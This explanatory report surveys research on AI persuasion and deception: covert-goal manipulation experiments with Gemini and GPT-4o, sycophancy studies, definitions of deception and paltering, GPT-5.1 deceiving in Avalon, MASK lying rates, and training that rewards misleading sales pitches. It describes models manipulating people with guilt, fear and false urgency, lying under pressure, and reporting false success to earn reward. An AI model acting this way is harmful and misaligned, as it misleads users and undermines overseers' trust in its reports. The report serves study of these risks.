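Even among uncertain people, some were much easier to move than others. The researchers estimated each person's "swing", the gap between where bunking and debunking would leave their belief. It averaged 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in both directions, while people who used it often were harder to move. Political views, religiosity and age made no reliable difference. The swing also varied by theory, from 18.3 points for a cover-up at Area 51, an American military base associated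 with UFO stories, to 38.7 for the claim that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job.

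## Where does persuasion become manipulation, and how is it measured?

If an AI invents evidence for a conspiracy theory but convinces no one, whether it has harmed the people it talked to depends on what counts as harm. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* distinguishes two kinds. Process harm occurs when the AI subverts a person's reasoning, whatever happens afterwards. Outcome harm occurs when the person ends up worse off, however the AI persuaded them.

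Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. Suppose an assistant gives a man accurate reasons to eat more healthily. He weighs them up and agrees, but his new diet gradually turns into an eating disorder. There was no process harm, because the assistant respected his reasoning. Now suppose a fitness coach shames a client about her body until she starts to exercise, and she becomes healthier. Despite the good outcome, the coach used her shame to override her judgment, which is a process harm. Many philosophers consider manipulation wrong in itself, although they accept that other considerations can outweigh the wrong.

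Evaluators can look for process harm by reading what a model writes before its release. Harmful outcomes are harder to predict, because advice to count calories may help one person but endanger another who is underweight. But process harm also depends partly on the listener. *A Mechanism-Based Approach* doesn't count an argument as rational persuasion if it uses technical language the listener can't follow.

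### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, an attempt to measure both kinds of harm. The study tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments. The US, the UK and India each had one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two food supplements, one of which was stronger but had more side effects or less certain side effects.

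The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions. In the explicit steering condition, the model had a covert goal, such as getting the participant to move money into the risky fund, and was told to use manipulative cues. In the second, the model had a covert goal but was instead told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. In the third, participants read six information cards that all favoured one side, without talking to an AI.

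The study looked for eight cues, chosen with the help of outside experts. The examples here are invented to show what a pushy fitness coach might say.

| Cue | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Makes someone feel that they have done wrong, or would do wrong by not acting | "You're letting your children down." |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a danger or makes one up | "Miss a month and your heart could give out." |
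| Othering and maligning | Sets up an "us" and a "them", and blames "them" unfairly | "Lazy people are why your insurance costs so much." |
| Doubt in environment | Undermines trust in the people and institutions around someone | "Your doctor just repeats what drug companies tell her." |
| Doubt in user's perception | Makes someone question their own memory, abilities or view of events | "You only think you felt fine last week." |
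| False promises | Offers a reward that is very unlikely to arrive | "You'll lose ten kilos by Friday." |
| Social conformity pressure | Pushes someone to follow the norms of another person or a group | "Everyone else in your office has joined." |
| False urgency or scarcity | Stresses a deadline or a shortage to force a decision | "There's one place left, and it goes at noon." |

A second language model judged whether each response contained any of these cues. The researchers had checked this judge only on political conversations, so they report cue rates only for the policy experiments. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses with explicit steering and 8.8% with the covert goal alone. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning were the most common.

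A rate of 8.8% per response can add up over a conversation. Each one had at least five exchanges, and if every response had the same independent chance of containing a cue, the chance of meeting at least one in five responses would be

1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ ≈ 0.37

The true figure is probably lower, because cues are likely to cluster in certain conversations. Still, models do seem to produce more cues when they have a side to argue for. The researchers also simulated conversations, with another model playing the participant. Cues appeared in 22.3% of responses when the tested model had a covert goal, but in only 1.9% when it was told to help the participant decide.

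All these rates depend on the judge. It labeled 94.8% of clear examples correctly, but matched human raters' labels on only 57.3% of a harder set. When experts reviewed a few of the hard cases, their agreement with the judge was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with the ordinary raters was slightly below 0. People can evidently read the same definition of an appeal to fear and disagree about whether a sentence is one, so small differences between models' cue rates wouldn't mean much.

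### Did the model change people's minds?

The study measured efficacy in four ways, two for beliefs and two for behaviour. A belief counted as *flipped* if it crossed the midpoint of the scale to the side that the model or the cards favoured. If a participant already leaned that way or had no leaning, the belief counted as *strengthened* if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. The behavioural measures were whether participants made a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and whether they made one that involved giving up or risking part of their bonus.

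The researchers reported each result as an odds ratio, which compares people who talked to the model with people who read the cards. In finance, 327 people flipped after explicit steering and 175 didn't, while 153 flipped after reading the cards and 282 didn't. The odds ratio is

(327 / 175) / (153 / 282) ≈ 3.44

A ratio of 1 would mean the model did no better than the cards. After talking to the model, 65% of people flipped, compared with 35% after reading the cards.

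| Measure | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Flipped belief | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Each cell gives the result for explicit steering before the slash and for the covert goal alone after it. The model had its largest effects on beliefs in finance. In policy, it beat the cards on beliefs and petitions, but not reliably on donations. In health, it had no reliable effect on behaviour, and with the covert goal alone it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

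The differences between domains come partly from the cards. In health, the cards strengthened the beliefs of 58% of the people who were neutral or already leaned the cards' way, compared with only 17% in finance. After explicit steering, the figures were 59% in health and 49% in finance. The model's odds ratio is therefore close to 1 in health, even though it strengthened beliefs more often there than in finance. However, it flipped more people's beliefs in finance (65%, compared with 55% in health). The health cards imitated reviews from a focus group, which may have been more convincing than the analysts' arguments on the finance cards.

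Results for India also differed significantly from those for the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In the health and policy experiments, Indian participants were more willing to sign up or give up money, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons are good evidence that results from one country may not apply in another. They don't show that Indians are easier for an AI to manipulate, because they combine all three conditions, including people who never talked to an AI.

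### More cues, but not more success

Explicit steering more than tripled the rate of cues in the policy experiments but made no significant difference to any of the four measures of efficacy there. Participants were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group or cast doubt on their sources of information.

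These are correlations, and the researchers revised them after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. They also didn't adjust for the number of cues and outcomes they compared. Failure could lead to guilt appeals rather than result from them. A model might try guilt only after its arguments have failed, in which case guilt would be correlated with failure even if it helped a little. Still, the results don't support the idea that evaluators can predict how many people will change their minds by counting manipulative cues.

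The participants hardly seemed to mind the extra cues. They rated the policy model's helpfulness at 4.24 on a five-point scale with explicit steering and 4.25 with the covert goal alone. They noticed a little of the bias, and rated the explicitly steered model as slightly less balanced (3.50 compared with 3.70).

The efficacy measures count everyone who changed their mind, whatever the reason, so they can't show that manipulation caused the change. Even with explicit steering, about 70% of responses in the policy experiments contained none of the eight cues. Someone might also have ignored a manipulative message and been convinced by a good argument. This is why the researchers call the measure *persuasive* efficacy. Comparing the model with cards can't separate the effect of manipulation from that of good arguments, since conversations tend to persuade better than fixed text anyway. A better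 comparison would be with a model that argued openly and honestly for the same side.

It is also unclear whether anyone ended up worse off. The researchers invented the funds, supplements and organisations that asked for donations, and told participants so afterwards. Until then, participants thought they were giving up part of a real bonus, so they had some reason to choose carefully. But they stood to lose at most about £3, and no fund or supplement was the wrong choice. Someone the model talked out of the risky fund may even have made a better decision. The study therefore uses a change of mind as a stand-in for outcome harm. It can't show whether people would be as easy to persuade with their savings at stake and time to check the model's claims.

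### Choices with a wrong answer

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring outcome harm in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* by giving each choice one good option and three bad ones. Each of the 233 participants faced three imaginary situations. About half made financial choices, such as buying a fitness tracker, where the bad options were a likely scam, a product over budget and a cheap one with an expensive subscription. The others decided how to deal with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. The good option was to tackle the problem, and the bad ones were to withdraw, vent or blame themselves.

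Participants rated the options, talked to an agent based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. A neutral agent tried to help. A second agent had a hidden goal of scoring points, with 100 for steering the participant to a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones, and none for the good one. A third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

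| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, to a bad option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial, towards the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional, to a bad option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional, towards the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The first two figures match the paper's results section and detailed tables, but its abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3%.) Changes to a bad option include switches from one bad option to another, so 61.4% isn't the share of people whom the agent talked out of a good choice. Many people who talked to the neutral agent also changed to a bad option, though it wasn't trying to make them. The hidden goal added about 30 percentage points in both domains.

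Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to do harm and that the list of tactics added little. But besides a hidden goal, their second agent had the participant's personality scores and was instructed to reason about the participant's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before each reply. GPT-4o may also have known the listed tactics already, so the result is weak evidence that tactics don't matter.

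The agent with the list mostly used pleasant tactics. Pleasure induction (getting people to imagine how happy an option would make them), diversion, justification and charm made up more than four fifths of its responses in both domains. Guilt trips made up only 2.4% in financial conversations and 5.1% in emotional ones. None of the four main tactics has a clear counterpart among the eight cues in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, so a model could have a low cue rate and still steer people towards bad choices in a friendly way.

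Few participants reported noticing the manipulation. In the financial group, 86.8% called the agent with a hidden goal helpful, and only 13.2% mentioned signs that it was trying to influence them. For the agent that also had the list of tactics, 28.9% did. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so that increase could be due to chance. In the emotional group, fewer than one in ten mentioned any influence from either manipulative agent. The researchers didn't ask directly about hidden motives, so some people may have had suspicions they didn't report.

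The situations were still imaginary. Participants chose for someone else's needs and budget and lost nothing by choosing badly, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own money. On the other hand, the study excluded people with mental or physical illnesses, who might be easier to manipulate. The researchers also decided which answers were right. Their judgment is fairly safe when the choice involves a likely scam, but some people might reasonably prefer to vent to a friend after a bad day at work.

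### Flattery without a hidden goal

The agents in both studies were trying to get people to make a particular choice. A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with, flattering or validating them too much, which AI researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law.

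The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of their examples. Someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether this was all right. The most popular human reply on Reddit explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o told the person, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable", and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

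Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test the effects of such agreement. In one, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight exchanges. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title, the sycophantic version was instructed to answer as someone who considered the user's actions "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". It was not instructed to make the user do anything. But a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship than a conversation with a less agreeable one.

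The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, not whether they apologised. Comparing two chatbots also can't show whether the sycophantic one hardened people's positions or the other one softened them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which included a control group, found some support for the second explanation. Ordinary chats slightly weakened people's initial leanings, while more sycophantic chats had no clear effect. If the same is true of quarrels, the main harm of flattery may be that people miss a correction they would otherwise have received.

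It is debatable whether a chatbot that agrees with everyone is manipulating them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* defines manipulation as deliberate, and the chatbot may have no aim that fits this definition. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) argues that a language model's behaviour can be manipulative without intent. Its test is whether the person's response benefits the model according to the objective it was trained on. If training rewards answers that users like, flattery meets that condition even though nobody planned it.

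Nor does flattery have to exploit a flaw in anyone's reasoning. Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister and thinks there is a 50% chance that she was in the right. A frank friend would side with her 80% of the time if she was right and 30% of the time if she was wrong. If the friend sides with her, she should raise her estimate to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 0.73

A chatbot that always agrees gives her no information, so she should stay 50% confident that she was right. If she mistakes it for a frank friend, she will also go to 73%, and her only error is about the source. If she is more cautious and thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be frank or to always agree, she would expect agreement 90% of the time if she was right and 65% if she was wrong, so its agreement would still raise her confidence to 58%. If she decides not to apologise as a result, her sister is harmed too, which a test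 of whether the user is worse off would miss.

People can recognise sycophancy when researchers ask them about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be sycophantic much higher for uncritical agreement and obsequiousness, and somewhat higher for excitement. Sycophancy seems harder to spot when people are trying to get something done. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Most couldn't tell them apart, and they found both equally helpful.

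Warning people that a chatbot may be sycophantic may reduce the risk without removing it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated chatbot users who updated their beliefs perfectly rationally. Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic were much less likely to spiral into a false belief, but a sycophantic chatbot still generally put them at greater risk than one whose errors were unrelated to their opinions. They quickly grew sceptical of a chatbot that flattered them very often, so one that flatters people only sometimes may be harder to guard against.

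## When do AI agents deceive?

Suppose Anna is free at eleven, two and four tomorrow, but her assistant tells Ben that she is free only at four. This is an error if a calendar fault hid the other two times from the assistant, and a lie if the assistant could see them. The assistant could also mislead Ben without saying anything false, by writing that Anna has a call at nine and a lunch at one but could do four. Ben would probably conclude that the rest of her day is full. This is called paltering, and GPT-4o also relied on it when it used accurate facts to argue for conspiracy theories.

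The error and the lie use the same words, so Ben can't tell them apart by reading the message. He would have to know what the assistant believed. Researchers disagree about whether he would also have to know what it was trying to achieve.

### Intention or effect

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines lying as stating something that differs from one's belief, intending that someone accept it as true. This excludes honest errors, but it also excludes paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements.

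*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) summarises a definition of deception by Ward and colleagues that includes paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements. An agent deceives a target about a proposition if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the proposition, and the agent doesn't believe it. The agent causes the decision intentionally if it would be willing to act differently were the outcome it wanted certain anyway.

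In the paper's example, a defender who may be strong or weak faces an attacker who attacks only if the defender retreats. A weak defender stands its ground, and the attacker stays away. If the attacker were never going to attack, the weak defender would retreat, so it must have stood its ground to prevent an attack. The same test works for Anna's assistant. If it would have sent Ben the full list of free hours had he been certain to accept four o'clock, it left out the other hours to influence his answer.

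*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines deception without referring to intention, drawing on biologists' work on animal signals. Under this definition, a signal is deceptive if the receiver's action benefits or could benefit the sender, the action is reasonable given what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the sender's own. Park and colleagues, who called Cicero deceptive, also left intention out, defining deception by the false beliefs a system causes in pursuit of something other than the truth.

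The table applies the three definitions to Anna's assistant. In every row but the first, the assistant chose its message to influence Ben.

| What happens | Lie? | Deception, if it requires intention? | Deception, judged by effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault hides two free hours, and the assistant says only four is free | No | No | No |
| It sees all three hours, says only four is free, and Ben agrees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
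| It mentions two busy hours and four o'clock, and Ben assumes the rest are taken | No | Yes | Yes |
| It says only four is free, but Ben doesn't believe it | Yes | No | No |
| It says only four is free, and Ben agrees, but the other hours have just filled up without its knowledge | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row is odd because Ben ends up with a true belief. For deception, Ward and colleagues require that his belief be false, while Chen and colleagues require only that it differ from the assistant's.

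Habits are a more common source of disagreement. Suppose the assistant learned in training to tell everyone that Anna's week is packed, even people who have already agreed to her favourite hour. It isn't trying to influence them, so the habit fails the test for intention. But the phrase could still get Anna better hours by misleading people who haven't agreed yet. Chen and colleagues suggest three signs that a false statement is strategic rather than a mistake: it becomes more likely when it benefits the agent, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver does. The habit shows only the last two signs, so it is a borderline case even by their criteria.

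Someone who only wants to protect Ben may only need to know whether the assistant misleads him. Intention matters more for predicting what the assistant will do next. If Anna blocks one misleading phrase, an assistant that used it out of habit may stop misleading people, but one that chose it for its effect has a reason to look for another. Both approaches still raise the question of what a machine believes, because both compare the target's belief with the agent's.

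### What deception requires

Chen and colleagues sort the abilities behind deception into perceiving, planning and performing. Perceiving includes theory of mind, which Anna's assistant would use to work out that Ben can't see her calendar. It also includes knowledge of the world, the assistant's own abilities and its situation. Planning means comparing possible messages, anticipating Ben's replies and keeping a story consistent across messages. Performing means carrying out the plan by writing something persuasive or using a tool such as the calendar.

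An honest assistant needs all these abilities too. Simple deception may need far fewer of them, since some autistic participants in an earlier study won a deception game even though they couldn't say where their opponent would look. The scheme therefore describes elaborate deception better than it describes the minimum needed to deceive.

Chen and colleagues argue that an agent deceives only when it has these abilities and an incentive to deceive, and something in the situation triggers the behaviour, such as weak supervision or pressure to satisfy a user. Their account adapts the "fraud triangle", an older explanation of why employees commit fraud.

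They describe three ways training can create an incentive to deceive. A model may imitate deceptive writing in its training data. Its rewards may favour something other than what the developers wanted. Or it may learn a goal that matches the developers' goal in training but differs from it in new situations.

People can reward an AI assistant for lying even if none of them wants to be lied to. Suppose they rate the assistant's reports on its work, giving 0.3 to an honest report of failure, 0.9 to a report of success they believe, and 0 to a report they catch as false. If they catch false reports with probability c, a false report of success earns 0.9(1 − c) on average, which is more than 0.3 whenever c is below two thirds. If they catch half the false reports, for example, lying about a failure earns an average of 0.45, compared with 0.3 for admitting it.

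### Games in which lying is allowed

Games offer the clearest evidence that AI agents can deceive, because the rules give them a reason to do so and the researchers know the truth. Chen and colleagues cite AI systems that bluff at poker and one that feinted in the strategy game StarCraft II. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) uses Avalon, a game of hidden roles in which players talk to each other, so deception has to work in conversation.

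In the five-player version, three players are good and two are secretly evil. The group sends teams on up to five missions. The good side needs three successes, but an evil player on a team can secretly make its mission fail. One good player, Merlin, knows who the evil players are but has to hide this. If the good side wins three missions, the evil side can still win by guessing who Merlin is.

All the players were copies of GPT-5.1, and they played 188 games in groups of five to ten. In most games, they kept notes on the other players from one game to the next. Ellawela varied how much the model reasoned in 18 of the five-player games, from an average of 7.5 seconds per decision at low effort to 107 seconds at high effort.

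Evil players can gain trust by letting an early mission succeed and sabotaging a later one. This deceives the other players through an action, without a lie. Evil players did this in 9 of 12 games (75%) at medium or high effort and in 27 of the 76 five-player games (36%) at low effort. In one game, a player let two missions succeed before sabotaging any, so the good side needed only one more success.

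Twelve games is a small sample. If the tactic had appeared in two fewer, the rate would have been 58% instead of 75%. The games also weren't independent, because players could remember a trick from one game and use it in the next. The tactic appeared in five of six games at medium effort and four of six at high effort, so it didn't steadily increase with effort.

Memory may also help the good side. Evil players won 40 of 60 games in one set where players kept their notes, and 48 of 60 in a matching set where they didn't. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that past dealings make deception harder. But a good reputation could also help a deceiver. In a 50-game series, the two players whom others had described most favourably by game 20 joined 46% more teams afterwards than the two described least favourably, and any player could be evil in the next game.

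None of this measures how often GPT-5.1 deceives people when it has a choice, because Ellawela's prompt told evil players to "deceive and create confusion while appearing trustworthy". A player that refused would have played badly.

### Honesty under pressure

Many earlier tests confused honesty with knowledge, so Ren and colleagues built a benchmark, MASK, to measure honesty separately. It tests a model on the same fact in two ways. Suppose a model gives the 2020 US poverty rate as 11.4% in response to a neutral question. If it then writes in a politician's speech that the rate was below 5%, MASK counts this as a lie because the model has contradicted its own answer. If it had given 4% both times, it would have been wrong but honest.

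Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions to check that the answers are consistent. A model that answers inconsistently counts as having no belief, so the test can't classify it as lying. Another language model identifies the answer in each response, and a program compares the answers. When the researchers labeled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

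The researchers also let GPT-4o step out of its role and say whether it had lied. Its answers matched MASK's label in 83.6% of the clear cases, which makes it less likely that MASK misclassifies forgetfulness as lying.

In early 2025, ten leading models lied at rates ranging from 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2) on the MASK benchmark. Models trained with more computing power had more factual knowledge but tended to lie more often, with a rank correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty.

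The honesty score is 100 minus the percentage of lies. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private questions, scores now run from 42.4 to 96.3. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3 when it could reason before answering, GPT-4.5 scored 56.9 and DeepSeek V3 scored 44.5. These models are from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to newer ones. The top score has barely changed since September 2025, when an older copy of the leaderboard, Scale AI's *MASK*, listed it as 96.1.

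A model can get a high score without usually telling the truth, because evasive responses and responses from models with no stable belief count in its favour. These make up between 25% and 35% of responses. If 30% of a model's responses are of these kinds, a score of 95 means that it was honest 65% of the time and lied 5%. MASK also doesn't measure paltering or other omissions, so the assistant that mentioned only Anna's call and lunch would pass.

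Chen and colleagues claim that nobody can remove deception from a capable system without damaging its intelligence. Scores vary widely among capable models, which is hard to reconcile with such a strong claim. More reasoning doesn't consistently lead to more lying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.1 with extended reasoning and 72.3 without it, while o3-mini scored 46.8 at high effort and 49.7 at low, a difference within the margin of error. In Avalon, GPT-5.1 seems to have used extra reasoning to deceive better, but it had instructions to deceive.

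Developers now use MASK in their own safety reports, but the results are harder to compare because the reports use different versions of it. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) used the public questions, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) used a modified version, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports results from a version called MASK-Rectified. A model can also score higher on the public questions because its developer trained it on similar ones.

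A bad score for dishonesty doesn't necessarily stop a company from releasing a model. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical blog post, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for its coding model Grok Code Fast 1, above the 50% limit in its own framework. xAI argued that this wasn't a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant.

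### Does competition reward misrepresentation?

MASK applies pressure to a model after training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win customers, votes or attention makes it less truthful. They instructed two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to stay truthful while writing sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles.

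For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions of a text. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people, who each explained what they thought of both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of them chose. The table uses a variant in which the model also learned to predict their comments.

GPT-4o judged how many messages misrepresented the product or contained disinformation. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests with the original.

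| Trained for | Model | Gain (points) | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Votes | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Votes | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Engagement | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Engagement | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. That is a rise from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024, which is still substantial. The 14.0% increase in misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times, and in two of those rounds it found exactly the same rate before and after training. (The abstract pairs this 14.0% with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the gain comes from the other training method, which increased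 misrepresentation by only 5.7%.)

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar traits instead of by a biography. Misrepresentation in sales rose again, by 18.0% on average across the models and training methods. Disinformation in election messages didn't change on average, while disinformation on social media rose by 9.2%, compared with 71.1% for the first audience.

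Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But El and Zou didn't test whether the misleading pitches were the ones people chose. One trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description never mentioned the material. Buyers may have liked the false detail, or training may have favoured livelier writing that happened to include more mistakes.

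The automatic judge is another source of doubt. El and Zou compared it with human labels on ten misleading pitches and ten honest ones. It missed two of the misleading pitches and flagged none of the honest ones. But if it wrongly flagged 2% of honest pitches, which would be about as many as it flagged in total, a check of ten honest pitches would still find no errors 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). These false alarms would create a rise only if they became more common after training, which livelier pitches might cause.

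*Moloch's Bargain* is good evidence that training for approval can make some models less truthful, even when they are told to be truthful. It is much weaker evidence that competition always does so, since Llama's social media posts became both more appealing and more accurate. The audience also had no way to check claims or complain about bad products. With those options, it might have rewarded honesty more.

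### Is it only role-play?

One objection to many of these results is that researchers tell a model to play a liar and then report that it lies. A model that plays an evil knight may still be honest with its users, just as an actor can play a murderer without being dangerous.

The objection holds for Avalon but only partly for MASK. Scale Labs reports that 15–25% of the prompts in most MASK categories, and about half of those that request disinformation, directly ask the model to contradict its beliefs. These direct requests make up at most about 28% of the test. DeepSeek V3 lied on 55.5% of the prompts, so even if it obeyed every direct request, it must also have lied without one on at least 27% of all prompts.

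Those other prompts can still push a model to play a role. In the largest category, the prompt privately gives the model facts and encourages it to tell the user a false story. The prompt writers also looked for examples on which several older models would lie, so the scores are weak evidence of how often models lie in ordinary use. GPT-4o's readiness to admit its lies also fits the objection, because an actor can easily step out of a role, but a human liar may also confess once the pressure to lie is gone.

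Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest before the original prompts, which improved honesty by 12.2% for Llama 2 7B and 8.8% for Llama 2 13B but left many lies in place. If the models lied only because they were following instructions, the added instruction should have removed most of the lies. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the models still had the original instructions, and both were old and small.

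The objection is weakest where nobody asked for deception. El and Zou told their models to be truthful, and the models still made false claims, though some of these may have been mistakes. The vending agents were told to make money and deceived their suppliers, but they knew they were in a simulation. Lying in bargaining is also ambiguous, since a negotiator may see bluffing as part of the job.

A better experiment would vary the instruction to lie and the incentive separately. Suppose a model that hasn't been told to lie makes false statements in 3% of conversations when they don't benefit it and in 20% when they do. The instruction can't explain the 17-point increase, because it was absent in both conditions. If the rate instead stayed at 3% despite the incentive and rose only when someone asked the model to lie, role-play would be the better explanation.

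Role-play can also do harm. If a company tells its agent to play a salesman who lies, the customer is misled just as badly as if the agent had come up with the lie itself. The difference matters mainly for deciding what to fix. Refusing dishonest roles would stop the company's lies, but it might not stop an agent that lies whenever lying helps it reach its goal.

Outsiders can't make that distinction without seeing the tests. Suppose a developer shelves a model because it deceived people in internal tests, but doesn't publish the data. Nobody outside the company could calculate how often the model deceived people or check what instructions it had. Even without knowing whether the model had a general disposition to deceive, the developer could reasonably delay the release if the tests gave it enough reason to doubt that users could rely on the model.

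## What influence by AI has been seen outside experiments?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of mass persuasion by AI in elections and on social media and found almost none. AI systems out-argued champion debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and any political campaign or intelligence agency can now use similar models. If these models worked as well on the public as on paid volunteers, signs of mass persuasion should be visible.

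Attempts at influence are much easier to observe than their effects, because researchers can count a fake account's posts, but readers who change their minds after seeing them usually leave no record of it. Tadepalli therefore looked at the 2026 American midterm elections, where a large effect might show up in the results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending and lost badly. He argues that if the adverts had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

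This is weak evidence about the kind of persuasion the experiments measured. The money went on adverts made with AI, which people watch like any other advert, whereas the largest effects in the laboratory came from conversations. Republicans might also have lost by more without the adverts, and polls can be wrong by four points for many other reasons.

Tadepalli also writes that a few campaigns used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Of those who did, 10–20% kept talking to the chatbot for an hour or more.

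### Reach, attention and trust

Suppose, generously, that everyone who replied changed their opinion as much as people did in the experiments with debaters, by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The average change among all the targeted voters would be

0.017 × 13 ≈ 0.2 points

Nobody would notice this effect in an election where the polls were off by four points. The results would look much the same even if chatbots were as persuasive as they were in the laboratory, so we can't tell from the midterms whether chatbots fail to convince voters or just fail to reach them.

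Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that reaching people is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter, including getting their attention, costs $48–75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million could therefore persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 people with AI, instead of 10,000. The advantage is modest because, although AI makes the conversation almost free, the campaign still has to pay for the attention.

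Researchers who run the experiments have the same reservation. UK AISI says it is unclear whether people would choose to have such long conversations with a chatbot outside a survey. In another experiment, closer to real politics, chatbots argued for leading candidates before national elections in the US, Canada and Poland. The chatbots changed voters' preferences more than political adverts typically do, but these voters had also agreed to talk to a chatbot.

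Tadepalli suggests two further differences between volunteers and the public. People who are willing to discuss an issue with a stranger may not hold strong views on it, and they tend to treat the AI in a study as a trustworthy source. The second point seems plausible because a university or government institute has in effect introduced them to the AI, whereas someone who gets an unexpected text message from a political party knows who sent it and what the party wants.

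The effects also fade, but probably not fast enough to explain why they are so hard to find. A campaign can send its messages in the last week before the vote. Fading matters more for campaigns that start early. If about 40% of the effect remained after a month, as it did for GPT-4o, the average change among targeted voters would fall from 0.2 points to less than 0.1.

Some persuasion may go unseen. *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026), an opinion piece in Daily Maverick, notes that only the user sees a private chat, so journalists and watchdogs can't expose a misleading one as they might a misleading advert. This could hide many attempts at persuasion, as well as small effects. It doesn't explain well why no large effects have been seen, because a big swing in votes would show up in the results even if nobody could see the conversations behind it.

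Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. His best guess, with moderate uncertainty, is that AI systems are somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. He rates them lower partly because he defines persuasion much more broadly, including capturing attention, building relationships and deceiving people, while Simon uses the word only for rational persuasion. A system could be excellent in Simon's sense and mediocre in Linch's if it persuades most of the people it talks to but can't get many people to start a conversation.

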